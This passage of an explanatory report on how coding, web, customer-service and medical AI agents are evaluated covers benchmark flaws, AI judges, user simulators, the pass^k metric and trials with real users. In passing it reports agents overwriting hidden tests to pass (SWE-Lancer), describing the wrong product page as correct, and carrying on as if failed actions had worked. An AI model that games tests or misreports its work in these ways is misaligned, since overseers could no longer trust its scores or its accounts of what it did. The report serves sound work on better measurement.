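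OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's review of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, reports that AI agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Some tests were again too strict. Others checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Because some faults lower scores and others raise them, adding or subtracting a few points can't correct a score.

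These problems extend beyond code. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers two conditions for a trustworthy result. *Outcome validity* means an agent passes the check if and only if it has done the task. *Task validity* means an agent can do the task if and only if it has the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven violated outcome validity and seven violated task validity.

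| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the hidden tests | Up to 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout | 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the checks were written | 28 points too low for one agent |

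In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated customers. Some airline customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay as it was, so an agent that never replied passed these tasks. This agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. The end-state check correctly verified that the database was as it should be, but a real customer would at least want to hear that the ticket couldn't be changed.

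Developers can repair many such faults once they know about them. CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can break into websites, gave credit for one type of attack whenever a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the command had never run. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated scores by 32.5 points. Benchmark developers still use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific research problems, compares its design with the checklist. That design includes a separate agent that checks each run for cheating.

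### When rules and AI judges grade web agents

Web tasks often have many acceptable results, so it is hard to write a fixed rule for grading them. In one task from the WebArena benchmark, an agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The benchmark marked a full-sentence answer naming Acadia National Park as wrong because its rule accepted only the park's name.

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, measured how often this happens. Six web-agent specialists reviewed 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks and decided whether each had succeeded. A second specialist also reviewed a subset of the runs, and the two reviewers agreed 89.3% of the time.

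The benchmarks' own rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. Of the runs that the rules passed, the experts considered 83.8% successful. At these rates, the rules would pass about two runs for every three that the experts considered successful.

AI judges made the opposite mistake. The most precise of the twelve tested, based on GPT-4o, recognised 83.1% of the successful runs, but the experts agreed with only 69.8% of its passes. That amounts to about six reported successes for every five real ones. On WebArena, the three ways of grading the same runs gave these success rates:

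| Agent | Experts | AI judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, while both automatic methods put Qwen2.5-VL ahead by only two or three tasks. All three sets of scores come from the same runs, so luck in the agents' performance can't explain why only the experts found a clear gap in GPT-4o's favor. A developer choosing between these models by either automatic score could have picked the worse one.

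The AI judges often accepted what the agent said about its own work. In one run, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found it, put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought the cereal. In another run, the agent opened the wrong product page but described it as the right one, and the judge agreed.

These judges used models from early 2025 or before. A more recent AI judge agreed well with people on the *Odysseys* web tasks when it assessed each requirement separately. Lù and colleagues also relied on experts reading other people's requests, and the person who wanted the cereal might have judged the result more or less strictly than they did.

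### After the merge

A maintainer's approval also doesn't guarantee that a change does what it was meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen succeeded, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Agents had included tests with 28 of the changes, but in 17 cases those tests also passed on the original code, so passing them didn't show that the software had become faster.

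Weak tests seem common in agents' work. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 edits that coding agents made to test files and found that 80.2% contained only weak checks of the result or no explicit check.

*Who Finishes the Job* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents to see which needed fixing later. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. Almost nothing visible at merging distinguished the ones that would need a fix.

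One company's results look more reassuring at first. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the firm's developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share that reverted (undid) an earlier change did not rise.

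He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, the opposite of what we would expect if developers had split their work into smaller pieces to hit their target. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. AI accounted for only part of the doubling. After allowing for company-wide changes, they estimate that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

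The steady revert share is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it can miss faults that a team patches instead of reverting, or that nobody has noticed. People may also have become less likely to notice faults, because the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. He and colleagues say that their checks do not show the value of the added code, so the company could have built twice as many useful features, or many that its customers never wanted.

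*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further, to published software. It used data on more than 100,000 GitHub users to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

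| What the study counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. If those stages don't speed up, extra code waits in a queue. Their figures fit this explanation, but counting releases doesn't capture changes in what each one contains, since a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one.

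They then looked at whether people used the extra software. More new apps appeared in Apple's and Google's app stores and in the Chrome Web Store, but the number changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four sites, and a growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

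The study covers public projects and app stores, so it leaves out software that companies build for their own staff. It also estimates use from downloads and ratings, which are a poor measure of whether an app did what its maker wanted. Someone who asks an agent to build an app to track their own medication, and publishes it in case it helps others, may have what they wanted even if nobody else downloads it.

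## What changes when a real person is part of the task?

Someone who wants a medication app has to describe it and then judge whether the result is right. In most tests, the tester does both instead, writing a complete request and checking the answer. With a real user, information can be lost before it reaches the system, and again between the system's answer and what the user does with it.

### Medical advice that didn't get through

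*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured both losses. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in one or two of them. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. Four other doctors drew up the list of conditions that counted as relevant.

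Three randomly assigned groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the written scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage. The control group's figure is from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

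| | Model alone | Chatbot, in conversation | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | at most 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | at most 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | at most 34.5% |
| Control group | – | – | 47% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone and in about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants named one in no more than 34.5% of their final answers, which was a larger drop. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, participants passed on a relevant condition in only about half of the conversations where the chatbot named one.

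The models alone chose the correct course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants in all four groups chose correctly about 43% of the time, and the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

On their website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement than a chatbot. The trial supports this for naming a condition, but people with a chatbot were no worse than those without one at deciding whether to call an ambulance or stay at home.

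### Where the information was lost

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the information needed to identify the condition. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some participants mainly asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the chatbot could usefully say.

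A doctor would normally get the missing details by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new patients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched their final one. When a test starts from a well-written case, the model is given details it would otherwise have to ask for.

The chatbots also mixed right suggestions with wrong ones. They mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than random picks from the chatbot's suggestions would have. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot began with a correct answer and added incorrect ones after the participant gave more details.

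Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A user who saw only the second reply could not easily tell that it was wrong. However, some participants steered the conversation away from mistakes. The sample of 30 conversations is also too small to show how common each problem was.

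### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the problem. For the first, they selected 236 medical exam questions from the MedQA collection that involved the same conditions as the scenarios. The models' accuracy on these questions was largely uncorrelated with how well participants did on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly.

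The second test replaced each participant with a language model prompted to act as the patient. The model received the scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the human participants' results.

Simulated patients' results were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. If simulated patients using GPT-4o did 30 points better at choosing an action in one scenario than in another, real participants did only about 10 points better. For naming conditions, the two groups' results were unrelated. Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

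The simulation captured part of the problem. Its 60.7% accuracy at naming conditions was much closer to the results with people than the 94.9% the models achieved alone. A developer who used it would have known that conversation made the task harder, but would still have expected nearly twice as many correct answers as people gave.

### Newer models and trained users

The participants used these chatbots between August and October 2024, and today's models are far stronger. A stronger model might ask for the missing symptoms or give a clearer recommendation, so the losses may have changed considerably. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but did not know whether real users would benefit.

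The closest repeat is *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial run by Huazhong University of Science and Technology and described on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. Its 6,360 participants answered once without help and again after using either a DeepSeek model or a search engine, which lets researchers measure how much each tool changes a person's first guess. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

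Newer models may help less with deciding what care to seek than their exam scores suggest. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases without users. The best, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, had 5,000 US adults search the web, which slightly improved their diagnoses but not their choice of care.

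A chatbot that leads the conversation might lose less information than one that waits for questions. Google tested one that took medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, but they made corrections or additions in up to six chats. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether patients were better off.

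People with medical training have benefited from chatbots in some trials. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of those with a model got it right and none of the others did. Medical students know which findings matter and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits, which may be why they gained so much from help that members of the public couldn't use.

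A person assisted by a model can still do worse than the model alone. *Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis* reports that DeepSeek made interns at an intensive care unit faster and more accurate, but that the model alone was more accurate still. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined the results of many such studies and found that clinicians working with a model did not always beat the model alone. They called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. So even when a tool clearly helps, its score without users may overstate what users will achieve with it.

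### Replacing the customer with a program

Developers can't recruit a thousand people for every new version of an agent, so many use a user simulator. This is usually another language model with written instructions about who the customer is, what they want and what they know. It reads each message from the agent and writes the customer's reply until it ends the conversation.

The best assistant in the 2020 dialogue study did much worse with people than with simulated users. Simulators based on language models write much more natural sentences, but they also tend to make agents look better than they are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people.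 It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time.

Simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving complete information early and staying polite. A typical simulated customer opened with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a real one might just ask for help with a return "under Sarah". Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people than with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think this was because those models struggled to follow the task instructions, not because they were more realistic.

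The choice of user simulator also affects the agent's score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

### Errors that cancel out in the average

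Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks spread evenly across the agent's success rates with simulated customers, from 0% to 100%, so its average in simulation was 50%. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, a difference that seems fairly small.

But the simulated success rates were too low for some tasks and too high for others. With people in the US, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had never completed in simulation. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded in only 39.0% of attempts with them.

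How the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the first gap. They ran each task five times in simulation, and a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time. Some of the "impossible" tasks might therefore have succeeded in further runs. The size of both gaps is also uncertain because there were only three tasks at each difficulty level.

The average also hid differences between groups of users. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for US speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, although only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE. Success rates for participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43% and 47%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. A single simulated customer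 can't reveal such differences. The simulator's predictions were also less accurate for AAVE speakers than for Standard American English speakers.

Real people's judgments of whether a task succeeded can also differ from the test's result. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants judged 70.6% of the interactions that failed τ-bench's automatic check as successes. They judged 33% of those that passed as failures or only partial successes. The participants may have been too generous, since someone playing a role loses nothing if the order is wrong. Some of the automatic checks in this version of τ-bench were also faulty. Even a simulator with perfectly realistic replies would not fix this disagreement, because it is about what counts as success.

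### Do simulated users rank agents correctly?

Inflated success rates do little harm to a developer choosing between agents if every agent's rate is inflated equally. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu et al., 2026) tested whether simulators rank agents correctly. The study started with 351 real sessions of people working with agents on projects such as apps, games and designs. Six simulators replayed these sessions with nine agents, typically using a profile of the original user's goal, requirements and style. An AI judge scored how satisfied the simulated users seemed, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with one based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

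The simulator that best reproduced the real-user ranking, from a project called SimulatorArena, had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with it. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so about 30 pairs were in the right order and six were reversed. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like the real users, both overall and in individual sessions, but its correlation was only 0.44, or about ten reversed pairs. With only nine agents, the difference between the two simulators could be chance, but behaving like real users doesn't guarantee that a simulator will rank agents as they do.

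Simulated users sometimes accept work that an agent hasn't done. In one replayed session, the original user had asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. One agent made both images, but another wrote instructions for making them in a different program instead. The simulated user called both packages perfect. Simulated users can also do part of the agent's work. In another replay, the original user had only described what was going wrong with a program, but the simulated user found the faulty code and told the agent how to fix it.

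Such faults are easy to miss. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately broke a simulator in ten ways, for example by changing the user's goal or telling it to favour a particular agent. Three existing sets of quality checks detected only five or six of the ten faults, and their combined scores were higher for simulators told to approve broken work than for normal ones. The researchers' own checks detected all ten, but they designed them after seeing where the others failed.

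Some successful runs also depend on the simulated user breaking its own rules. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found such a breach in nearly a quarter of successful runs on tasks from the τ-bench family. Developers now use simulated users to train agents as well as test them, which could make the problem worse. An agent trained with simulated customers who always volunteer their order number may not learn to ask for it.

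### What simulators are good for

Without a simulator, many tests would realistically include no conversation at all. The trial by Bean and colleagues took nearly eight weeks. The researchers had to replace 98 participants when the chatbots failed to respond, and another 101 people dropped out partway through the scenarios. Paying participants £2.25 each cost only about £3,000, so time and organisation were probably bigger obstacles than money.

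Simulators also make some comparisons fairer. A person who has booked a flight with one agent will approach the same task differently with the next agent, whereas a simulator can start fresh each time. Testers can also run many versions of the same request, or include emergencies that would be dangerous to stage with real patients. If an agent deletes the wrong order in a simulated conversation, the developer has found a real fault, even if the simulated customer behaved unrealistically.

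Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. The developer should then report whether the agents rank the same with people as with simulators. Their participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role, so an agent meant for hospital patients or programmers would need a separate check with those users.

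## Which test designs expose the gap in long-horizon agents?

Simulated users make it practical to run an agent through hundreds of whole tasks. What a tester can learn from those runs depends on what they check at the end, how long the tasks are and how often the agent repeats them. Some failures show up only when a developer replaces part of the system, or when real people use the results.

### Checking the database after a live run

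Many closed-loop tests of customer service agents follow the pattern that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) set in *τ-bench*. The agent receives a company's rules, along with tools for reading and changing its database, and a language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the final database matches the one correct handling would have produced and that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed. The agent must pass both checks.

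In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both savings. To succeed, the agent must return the bottle, make no other change to the database, and include the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages. It can look things up and ask questions in any order.

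This design catches failures in which every action looks reasonable. In another task, a customer wanted to exchange two items from an order, but the rules allowed only one exchange per order. GPT-4o exchanged the first item correctly, which made it impossible to exchange the second. Wrong decisions of this kind made up 25% of the 36 GPT-4o failures that Yao and colleagues examined. In another 19%, the agent did only part of what the customer asked for, such as correcting the address on one order instead of all of them.

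A later benchmark shows that the problem persists in newer models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and staff support. Many failed runs ended normally after valid changes to the database, so a tester who looked only for successful tool calls could have counted them as successes. In about 80% of failures, averaged across models, the agent did not recover from a tool error or a failed lookup, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked.

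An agent can fail even when the final database is correct. It may return a water bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the company's rules but leaves the same record as a confirmed return. Li and colleagues also did not check the agent's final message in 477 of their 507 tasks, so an agent could pass after moving a hotel booking correctly but telling the guest the wrong date.

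Other benchmarks have extended the design. AppWorld also tests for unintended changes, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). τ²-bench adds technical support tasks in which the customer can also use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025). *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) changes the request while the agent is working. For example, someone wearing smart glasses might ask for more of the tortillas they are using, then ask for a spread as well. Any shopping cart that meets the final request, with nothing extra, counts as a success.

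These tests are fairly cheap to run. In 2024, a τ-bench retail conversation cost $0.61, so one pass through the 115 tasks cost about $70. Writing the tasks takes more work, because each needs an unambiguous result. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and revised those with suspiciously low success rates.

### Running the same task many times

A customer service agent handles the same kind of request thousands of times, so Yao and colleagues also measured consistency. Their metric, *pass^k*, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, which falls as k increases. It differs from the similarly named *pass@k*, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which rises with k.

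Pass@k is useful when a developer can generate ten programs and use unit tests to pick one that works. It is the wrong metric for an agent that changes flights, because once the agent has cancelled a booking by mistake, the customer can't choose a better attempt.

If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimates are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

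C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With six successes in eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 54%. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 96%. The tester then averages each estimate over all tasks.

GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the τ-bench retail tasks, but its pass^8, the rate of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. If every attempt at every task had independently had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. Failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks. For example, an agent that always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks and had a 48% chance on each attempt at the rest would score 61% on single attempts and 25% on pass^8.

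Li and colleagues ran each of their tasks 20 times. For four of the models, the table shows the share of tasks each model passed on every attempt and the share it never passed.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Passed all 20 | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 6.1% |

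Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 score about equally well on a single attempt, but Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra was also far more consistent than GPT-5.4, despite its lower average. A company using Astra could try to identify the kinds of request the model never handles successfully and send them to staff. Kimi-K3 succeeds at almost every task on some attempts, so a reliable way to detect and undo failed attempts would help it more than sending requests to staff.

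Repeated runs also magnify faults in the test. AI judges audited the simulated customers' follow-up messages and flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags. If such errors made 2% of conversations fail, even a perfect agent would pass all 20 attempts on only about 67% of tasks. The judges flagged 53 messages in 1,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and nine in 1,000 with Opus 5, so the simulated customers may account for some of GPT-5.4's inconsistency.

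Twenty attempts at a task cost 20 times as much as one, and they can't reveal problems with requests that the benchmark doesn't contain. They also can't correct a bad end-state check, so an agent that makes the same undetected mistake every time gets a perfect pass^k score.

### Making the tasks longer

A developer can also test an agent on progressively longer versions of a task to find where it breaks down. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built the HORIZON benchmark this way in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They inserted necessary steps into some tasks and made others by joining several short tasks.

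The steepest reported drop came from a test in which simulated robot arms handled coloured cubes. The agent had to write a plan of simple actions, such as moving an arm or closing its gripper, and the researchers judged whether the plan had worked. As the tasks grew longer over four levels, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and then 7%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 4%.

Independent errors can't explain this decline. With a 93% chance of success on each short task, GPT-5-mini would have to do more than 30 in a row before its chance of completing them all fell to 7%, and the actual sequences were much shorter. Joining tasks creates new problems, such as knocking over one object while moving another. The exact shape of the decline is uncertain because the standard deviation across three runs was as high as 23 points.

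For the web and operating-system tasks, Wang and colleagues started from ones that GPT-5-mini had completed perfectly in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the success rate would have dropped somewhat on a second run even if the tasks had stayed the same length. A tester can avoid this by choosing the tasks with one set of runs and measuring the starting success rate with another.

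Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in four groups, from those that take a person up to five minutes to those that take two hours or more. Each model attempted each task three times. These four models show how much short tasks can conceal:

| Model | Success on tasks of up to 5 minutes | Success on tasks of 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 66.7% |
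| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 54.5% |

Short tasks can fail to distinguish between models that differ greatly on long ones. In Khanal and colleagues' results, Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B differed by one point on the short tasks and 20 on the longest. The evidence that model rankings truly reverse is weak. Khanal and colleagues emphasise that GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place on short tasks to fourth on the longest, but the top four models were within two points of each other on short tasks, which is less than the margin of error, and another set of results in the same paper puts GLM-4.5 Air fourth at both lengths.

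The type of work mattered as well as its length. The average partial score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but barely changed on document tasks, from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25, so the time a task takes people is a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to go wrong.

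This also complicates METR's 50% time horizons, which measure task length in human working time. According to Khanal and colleagues, METR found that these horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, accepts the measured growth but does not treat it as a settled law. Researchers dispute whether tasks are comparable across generations of models and whether the results carry over to messier work. The survey also notes that the same model can complete longer tasks with better surrounding software, so a time horizon describes the whole system.

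Long tests can be inexpensive if the models are cheap. Khanal and colleagues estimate that their 23,392 runs cost $80 to $120 in total, or less than a cent each.

### Replacing one part of the system

The designs above show that an agent fails, but they often don't show which part is responsible. To find out, a developer can replace one part, keep everything else the same and measure the change in task success. The 2020 dialogue study used this method and found that a wording module with a high BLEU score made the best assistant worse.

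The simplest test design is to remove one part of the system, though how much that part matters depends on the rest of the system. When Yao and colleagues removed the company rules from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks, where it had apparently been relying mostly on common sense. GPT-3.5 lost only about one point on the airline tasks, probably because it hadn't been able to apply the rules when it had them.

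Adding a component to an agent can also expose the gap. Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a notepad whose contents stayed in view at every step. None of the ten models got a better partial score on long tasks with it, and Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. They suggest that writing and rereading the notes used up steps and context space, which a test of the notes' accuracy would not have detected.

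A developer can also replace one component with a perfect version to measure the most that improving it could help. In SpeechEvalX, for example, replacing the best recogniser's transcripts with perfect ones raised the share of correct actions by only about seven points.

*EgoUseBench* allows a similar comparison, with websites and final goals matched across conditions. Its agents completed an average of 63.4% of tasks when they had to work out the request from live video, 64.2% when they received the video in advance, and 86.1% when they had explicit written instructions. Most of the loss therefore came from difficulty understanding what the camera wearer wanted, and little came from having to follow the video live.

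Replacing one part at a time can still mislead. Suppose a booking needs both a correct flight search and a correct payment, and each independently works 70% of the time. The agent then succeeds 49% of the time. Perfecting either part raises this to 70%, a gain of 21 points, but perfecting both raises it to 100%, a gain of 51 points, which is more than the two separate gains combined. If each part could instead make up for the other's failures, the separate gains would add up to more than the joint gain. Testing every combination avoids this problem, but the number of systems to test grows quickly, since four parts with two versions each make 16 systems.

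### Asking the person who would use the result

A travel plan can match the dates and budget in a database and still include a four-hour wait at midnight that the traveller would never accept. To find such failures, a tester can show results to the intended users without saying which system or person produced each one. METR's study of code maintainers used this design.

Tests should include human-made results, as that study did, to show how strict the judges are. It also helps to ask people whether they would accept each result before asking which they prefer, because they can prefer one of two results without being willing to use either.

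For some work, expert judgement is the only practical check. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) tested agents on turning visual designs into working web pages and on producing teaching videos. Four experienced engineers wrote the scoring criteria for the web pages, based on events a judge could verify, such as whether the agent had inspected the design before writing code. Three AI judges scored 92 runs. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.46 with criteria written by an AI and 0.60 with the engineers' criteria. Human preferences supported the main division in the resulting ranking.

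Expert criteria make AI judges more consistent, but consistent judges can still miss what matters to a particular user. People also miss things, and a traveller may approve an attractive itinerary without noticing the wrong surname on the ticket. This design therefore works best alongside an end-state check.

### Trials and follow-up with real users

In a randomised trial, a company randomly assigns customers to the new agent or the existing service and compares the outcomes. Without random assignment, customers with simple trips might be more likely to choose the agent, which would make it look better than it is. Trials can reveal losses that arise when people interact with the system, as in the medical advice trial by Bean and colleagues.

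The comparison must include every customer assigned to each group, even those who gave up. Otherwise an agent could raise its success rate by driving away customers with difficult requests. The company should also randomise by customer rather than by conversation, since someone who fails with the agent may call back and reach a person.

A rough formula for the number of customers needed in each group is:

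n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement in success rate from 60% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 1,500 customers per group. For an improvement from 60% to 61%, it would need about 38,000 per group.

Such trials take months and expose real customers to mistakes. They also provide little evidence about rare, serious errors. If a company sees none in n bookings, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, so 300 clean bookings can't rule out a rate of 1%. Follow-up after the trial is the only practical way to find errors that are rare or that appear late, such as a hotel that has no record of the guest.

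### Matching the design to the failure

| Design | Failure it can expose | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live run with an end-state check | Valid steps that lead to the wrong result | Broken rules or false statements that leave the record correct | Writing unambiguous tasks |
| Repeated runs | Success that depends on luck | A mistake the check never detects | One full run per attempt |
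| Increasing task lengths | Breakdown on long work | Whether length or difficulty caused it | Long tasks and runs |
| Replacing one part | A part that scores well but doesn't help | Effects that need two changes at once | One full test per version |
| Blinded judgement by users | Results that pass but nobody wants | Faults that users can't see | Users' time |
| Randomised trial and follow-up | Failures in real use, including late ones | The cause, and very rare errors | Months, and harm to some customers |

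### A plan for a travel-booking agent

Suppose a travel company wants to know whether a new version of its agent for booking and changing trips is better than the old one. The company writes 200 tasks, 50 at each of four lengths, from changing one hotel night to rearranging a group tour while the customer keeps revising the request. An end-state check compares the bookings, payments and refunds with the acceptable results, and a second check looks for false statements in the agent's messages. Before testing either version, the company runs an agent that does nothing and improves the check for any task that agent passes.

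The company then has to decide how many times to repeat each task. The standard error of the average success rate, adapted from the formula that Li and colleagues use, is:

standard error = √((V + W/n) / T)

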